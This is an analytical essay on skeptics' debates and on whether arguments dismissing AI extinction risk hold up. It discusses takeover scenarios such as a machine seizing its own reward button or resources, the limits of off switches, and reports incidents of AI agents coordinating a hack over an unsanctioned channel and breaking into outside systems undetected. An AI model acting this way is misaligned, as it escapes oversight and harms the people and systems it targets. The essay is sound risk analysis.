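The skeptics answered within two days. Novella, in *John Horgan is "Skeptical of Skeptics"* (2016), linked to almost 40 articles on overdiagnosis from a single skeptical medical site. He wrote that skeptics already argued about the singularity, and that easy cases were useful for teaching people to take apart harder ones. He added that homeopathy was a multibillion-dollar industry and asked who else would oppose it. Alexander expected practice on easy cases to make people complacent rather than sharpen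 their judgment, but neither he nor Novella had measured the effect.

Loxton made a different defence in *Bigfoot Versus the Quest for World Peace?* (2016). In a 2012 survey, 7 percent of Americans said Bigfoot was definitely real, which comes to about 23 million people. Loxton knew of perhaps a dozen people who had done serious skeptical work on the subject. He didn't think one critic for every couple of million believers was too many, and he pointed out that nobody tells firefighters to solve murders instead. He accepted that tribalism was a problem among skeptics, and added that they had been writing about it for years.

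In a follow-up, Horgan conceded that skeptics were more varied than he had implied, and that he could have called the talk "Stuff You Care about Versus Stuff I Care About". He had never counted what skeptics write about, as a commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog complained. Novella's blog, at least, doesn't fit his charge, since hardly any of its posts were about Bigfoot. Horgan later changed the charge to say that Novella and his colleagues were gentler with mainstream medicine than with its rivals. Forty articles on overdiagnosis don't refute that, because an article can discuss a problem and still criticize it only mildly.

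Gelman also described a target between Bigfoot and string theory. Journals had published psychology studies so sloppy that nobody could learn anything from them, and news organisations had promoted the results. Criticising these studies requires some knowledge of statistics but not a doctorate in physics, and the people responsible for them have prestige. Such criticism is closer to what Yudkowsky was asking of skeptics than most of Horgan's examples are.

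### Must a critic defend something?

Yudkowsky suggested asking people to defend a belief outside the mainstream before giving them credit as rational skeptics.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who hosted *Rationally Speaking* with Galef, rejected this kind of demand, though he was not replying to Yudkowsky. *In defense of criticism (and skepticism)* (Pigliucci, 2012) starts from Francis Bacon, who divided the search for knowledge into a negative part, clearing away error, and a positive part, finding new truths. Pigliucci saw no reason why one person should do both, since science already divides its labour between theorists and experimenters, and some people are better at finding mistakes. He argued that a critic who shows that an idea is wrong helps everyone, even if he offers no replacement. He cited Penn and Teller's television show as an example of how entertaining good criticism can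 be.

Pigliucci is right about the value of criticism. If a critic lays out an argument you can check, or runs a fair test of a dowser, you don't need to know how good the critic's judgment is in general. Yudkowsky's question matters when you can't check the argument and have to decide how far to trust the critic. Even then, the critic doesn't need a theory of his own. Yudkowsky admired the psychologist Robyn Dawes for attacking psychotherapy and ink-blot tests when educated people still respected them, which was purely negative work but showed that Dawes was not following the crowd. A skeptic can pass Yudkowsky's test by criticising something his friends believe, so Yudkowsky's position is closer to Pigliucci's than it looks.

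### Hallquist, Alexander and the experts

Topher Hallquist, an atheist blogger who had written for LessWrong and signed up for cryonics, said the rationalists had their own trouble with judgment. In a 2015 essay, he accused the community of being against "scientific rationality". Alexander's long reply on Slate Star Codex, *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, quotes much of the essay.

Hallquist's best argument was a defence of the rules of science. Yudkowsky had written at length that an ideal reasoner would not need them. Hallquist replied that people are not ideal reasoners, and that dropping the rules because an ideal reasoner could do without them is like abolishing the police because Superman doesn't need them. He thought peer review and slow testing might be the only way for ordinary people to make progress on hard questions. He also found the complaint about thirty wasted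 years strange, since a person either has a faster method or does not. Someone who shows that experts make mistakes has not shown that they would make fewer themselves.

Alexander replied that he wanted "to give experts better tools" rather than replace them. Two leading psychiatrists would give him opposite answers to the same question about a treatment, each certain of being right, and he still had to tell the patient something. He also pointed to parapsychology, where a well-conducted review of experiments had found an effect that chance would produce less than once in eight billion tries. By the usual rules of science this looks like proof of psychic powers, but people reject it because the prior probability of such powers is so low and some hidden error is a better explanation.

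The traditional rules do need help from probability in that case. But the skeptics had handled such cases for decades with their maxim about extraordinary claims, so Yudkowsky mostly added precision and a wish to apply the rule everywhere. Whether studying it improves people's judgment is a separate question. Alexander described Yudkowsky's writings as a plea for textbooks on clear thinking, and said he would laugh at anyone who claimed to have perfected the art. He had no results showing that LessWrong's readers outperformed the experts, and Hallquist's point about Superman stands until someone produces such results.

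Alexander did better on the specific charges. Hallquist said Yudkowsky had not pointed readers to other views on quantum mechanics, but Alexander found a warning about rival views in the first post of the series, and a comment telling readers to check a textbook and ask a physicist. Alexander conceded that Yudkowsky was often overconfident and had read a controversial diet writer uncritically, though he thought Hallquist had misunderstood that writer.

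They also disagreed about cryonics. Hallquist defended Shermer's caution as reasonable and said that Yudkowsky was sure the procedure would work. Alexander showed that Yudkowsky was not sure. Yudkowsky gave the core technology an 80 to 90 percent chance of working, but success also required the cryonics companies to stay in business and humanity to survive, and he thought humanity's survival was the condition most likely to fail. Alexander guessed the missing figures and got an overall chance of about 7 percent. Hanson's estimate was 6 percent, and people who had signed up for cryonics gave an average of 12 percent.

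These numbers refute the charge that Yudkowsky was certain, but they also strengthen Shermer's case. If the supporters of cryonics think it will probably fail, a skeptic who expects it to fail agrees with them about the facts. They disagree about what to do with a small chance of an enormous benefit. Alexander explained the case for signing up as a bet, in which a few dollars a month buys perhaps a 10 percent chance of immortality. Scientific skepticism was designed to judge whether a claim should be believed, and it had no rule for a claim that was probably false but might still be worth acting on.

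## Why did prominent skeptics dismiss AI extinction risk, and do their arguments hold?

Shermer's January 2012 *Scientific American* column, *In the Year 9595*, describes the Singularity Summit, where he had listened to the believers and given a talk the previous October. He had to speak early because wireless interference had stopped a computer scientist's small swarm of robots from working, and nobody could fix it. He predicted of the singularity that "we are 10 years away ... and always will be." He thought AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, because neuroscientists could not yet explain how a roundworm thinks.

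In 2012 Shermer mostly made fun of hopeful predictions, in particular Ray Kurzweil's promise of immortality by 2045. By 2017 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had brought the fear of extinction by AI into the newspapers, and Shermer wrote two articles against it. One was another column, *Apocalypse A.I.* (Shermer, 2017), and the other was a longer piece for his own magazine, *Skeptic*, called *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat* (Shermer, 2017). Both discuss Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips, runs out of metal, and turns everything else within reach into paperclips, including people.

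*Skeptic* published an opposing article in the same issue, *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, by Matthew Graves. Graves was then a staff writer at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky had helped to found. That October, Émile Torres, who writes about existential risk, published a rebuttal of Shermer, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Torres, 2017).

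### A long chain of ifs

Shermer began with an argument from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering. Winfield thought AI could destroy us only if five things happened. People would have to build an AI equal to a human. The AI would have to come to fully understand how it works, and then improve itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence would have to start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice, and people would have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield concluded that the risk was "not impossible" but "improbable".

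The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The result depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the steps.

| Chance of each step | All five steps | If the first two are really one step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 6% |
| 70% | 17% | 24% |
| 90% | 59% | 66% |

Winfield listed five conditions but gave no probabilities for them, so the list could not show that the scenario was "improbable". Anyone can make a scenario look unlikely by splitting it into more steps and giving each one a modest chance.

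The last column of the table is based on an objection from one of Shermer's readers, who pointed out that it would be hard to keep a human-level AI from learning how it works. The second step may not even be necessary, because engineers improve AI systems they don't fully understand, and an AI could presumably do the same.

In reply to the chain argument, Graves accepted that a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts, and that vivid details make a story feel more likely while making it less likely. But he said he was arguing for an outcome, not for any particular path to it. Human-level AI might come from better algorithms, faster hardware, or copying what brain scans reveal. If three independent routes each had a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

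This is a good reply to the first step, but it helps less with the rest, because a catastrophe still requires a very capable AI, wrong goals and a failure to stop it. The chain argument leaves open how likely those are. Even a low probability would not be a reason to stop worrying, since a 3 percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 240 million expected deaths.

### Slow progress and the off switch

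Shermer also argued that AI had developed more slowly than people predicted, which left time to add safeguards at each stage. He quoted Eric Schmidt of Google, who suggested that humans would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. Shermer added that Google's DeepMind had already worked on a "big red button" for this purpose.

Torres replied that AIs, unlike cars, may be able to build better versions of themselves, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. An AI's speed could also make it hard for people to react. Torres calculated that a simulated human brain running a million times faster than ours, a figure Yudkowsky had used, could complete an eight-year doctorate in under five minutes. Graves didn't trust the red button because he thought researchers would have to solve several open problems before they could build a superintelligent system that would let people switch it off and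 repair it.

Slow progress was probably Shermer's best argument in 2017, since nobody could point to an AI that was speeding up AI research. The argument still looked respectable in November 2025, when El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no system had ever shown sustained self-improvement and that the curve of progress had no bend.

The argument looked much weaker a year later. In autumn 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Even so, it led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to bring their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to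 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* had described superintelligence arriving in 2027. They now expect that, unless the industry deliberately slows down, in 2027 a company will do better with AI researchers alone than it would with the best human team and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

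In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. Erdil doubts that AIs working with a fixed supply of computing power could keep finding large improvements for long. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is later than Kokotajlo's but only 28 years after Shermer wrote that human-level AI was centuries away.

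Whether people would notice in time is harder to judge. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of another company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. One break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, and an earlier search through roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

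A takeover would presumably be more conspicuous than a stray break-in during a test. But Schmidt assumed that noticing is easy, and evaluators don't find it easy. METR titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If a developer and an outside reviewer can study the same models and disagree about whether they have passed a warning threshold, relying on humans to notice is a weak safeguard.

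Outside reviewers also depend on what a company shows them. Anthropic shared a good deal of private data for the November review. A month earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

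METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, which gives Shermer's view some support. But that judgment covers only those models, and more capable ones could be more dangerous unless the safeguards improve as well.

### Male ambition

Shermer took his next argument from Pinker, who had defended CSICOP in the Mars dispute. In 2015 Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else, so being smart doesn't make anyone want to rule the world. He thought AI might just as well develop "along female lines", solving problems without any wish to dominate.

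Torres and Graves agreed with most of this. Neither expected an AI to be ambitious or cruel. Torres compared humanity to an ant colony that builders destroy to make room for houses, without hating ants. Graves pointed out that a machine without human aggression would probably also lack human empathy and fairness. It could still come into conflict with people, because computing power and raw materials are limited and useful for almost any goal.

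His example was a machine told to put one strawberry on a plate. If its only goal is to maximize the probability of success, it can always raise that probability a little further, perhaps by seizing the world's computers to check whether the strawberry is really there.

Pinker's premise that goals are separate from intelligence supports his opponents' case. If it is true, a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and nothing guarantees a harmless one. His suggestion that AI could develop along "female lines" only replaces one human temperament with another.

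Graves's argument also has a weak point, because it assumes that the machine maximizes some measure of success. He took this assumption from the standard mathematics of decision-making, but a system trained on a vast range of human writing might not behave that way. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about a version of this question when they discussed how much comfort people should take from present AIs mostly seeming nice. This possibility supports Pinker's conclusion better than his own argument does, because researchers can test it by studying how trained systems behave.

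In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker added that the fear is self-refuting because it assumes humans are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He argued that it also assumes the AI could rewire brains but would make elementary mistakes about what people meant.

The part about the AI is mistaken because a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. Graves imagined trainers who reward a machine by pressing a button. While the machine is weak, it gets the most rewards by pleasing them. Once it is strong enough to take the button, it can get more by pressing the button itself, even if it understands that the trainers never wanted this.

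Pinker's argument about human folly was stronger, since companies do test their models. But all four break-ins that Anthropic described happened during tests. People could also hand over control gradually, without making any single foolish decision. Graves expected companies to remove people from decision-making this way, because a system that decides well earns more when nobody has to check it.

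### Wanting without feelings

Shermer took another argument from the science writer Michael Chorost, who claimed that an AI without feelings can't want anything, and so can't act against human interests. Torres called this perhaps the worst error in the *Skeptic* article, since a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against the throttle will wreck a street without feeling anything. Torres also borrowed a better example from the existential-risk scholar Olle Häggström, who asked whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target. Unlike the bulldozer, which only goes forward, the missile changes course when its target moves. The argument that AI is dangerous only requires a system to "want" something in that sense, by adjusting what it does until it gets a certain result.

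Chorost argued that AIs that do want things would live among people who reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour, and would have to develop a moral sense to get by. Shermer later added that reasoning itself leads toward concern for others, an idea he took from the philosopher Peter Singer.

Shermer was in effect arguing that an AI without feelings has no goals, and that one with feelings acquires a conscience. The missile is a counterexample to the first claim, because it pursues a target without feeling anything. The second claim depends on people staying strong enough to punish the AI, which a superintelligence would put in doubt. Singer's idea doesn't solve that problem, because humans have reasoned about ethics for thousands of years and, as the filmmaker James Barrat wrote in a passage Shermer quotes, they still plough up the dens of field mice without consulting the mice.

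### No apocalypse so far

Shermer ended his column by citing "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". In *Skeptic* he listed earlier warnings about existential threats, including nuclear war, overpopulation, pandemics and asteroid strikes.

Anyone alive to check past predictions of human extinction will find that none came true, whether such disasters are common or rare. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the record by itself shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. Many of the items on Shermer's list were also warnings about what could happen. The danger of nuclear war may have been real even though no such war broke out, and people sometimes prevent a disaster because somebody warned them.

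The record of failed doomsday predictions is relevant to how much to trust people who make new ones. Those who announced that the world would end in a particular year used some method to choose the date, and the method failed. Shermer made the point better in 2012, when he wrote that he becomes suspicious whenever a forecaster expects the biggest event in history to happen in the forecaster's own lifetime. That is a fair reason to start with a low prior, as with any extraordinary claim.

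AI forecasters have also made dated predictions about smaller things, which people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantifiable measures had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. They then erred by predicting too little progress. In August 2026 even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, put the chance of the acceleration that the group believed it was seeing by November at less than 4 percent. The forecasters also keep changing their dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

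These forecasters have earned a hearing, but not much confidence in any particular year. Shermer's own forecast of "centuries" has done worse than theirs.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the related complaint that the extinction story as a whole can't be tested. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but people can check some of the steps, such as whether AI is accelerating AI research. Erdil himself has since put a probability on that acceleration leading to runaway progress.

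### What skeptics have said since 2023

Shermer wrote about the subject again in July 2024, in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. "Protopia" is the technology writer Kevin Kelly's word for slow, steady improvement. Shermer conceded more than he had in 2017. He recommended a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, on four risks: malicious use, a race between companies or armies, accidents inside organisations, and AIs that escape control. He then gave seven reasons to doubt that AI threatens humanity's existence, most of them familiar. He repeated Winfield's chain without numbers and Chorost's claim about feelings without replying to Torres. He also repeated Pinker's point that machines would have no drive for power, although the paper he had recommended warned that seeking power might sometimes be rational for an AI.

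His case against precaution was newer. He argued that nobody can prove a negative, that warnings cause needless alarm, and that pausing research would delay new medicines. That delay would do real harm. But his point about proving a negative applies the skeptics' burden of proof to a decision where it doesn't fit well. A government will have to decide whether to slow AI down before anyone has proved anything, and it can do so by comparing how likely and how harmful the outcomes of each choice are.

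Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind much more. The cognitive scientist and author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* succeeded Gardner as a columnist at *Scientific American*, wrote admiringly there about the *Skeptical Inquirer* in 1982, and became a fellow of the committee. For decades he thought machines that rivalled human minds were very far off. In a 2023 podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that recent progress terrified him and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. His reversal carries some weight because he had defended the opposite view for most of his career, but he did not offer a new argument that AI would kill everyone.

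Novella has come to treat AI as a serious danger for different reasons. He wrote *AI May Disrupt The Internet* on NeuroLogica Blog in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding security holes in software. He hoped people would one day look back on the problem as they do on the Y2K bug, "the disaster that never happened because we prevented it". He called for regulation and for international standards that include China, and compared AI to nuclear weapons, which also need agreements "so that we don't accidentally destroy our civilization". Novella was worried about insecure software and unregulated companies, and did not mention a superintelligence with goals of its own. Still, he was asking governments to act before a disaster happened, while Shermer had told readers they had plenty of time to deal with the threat.
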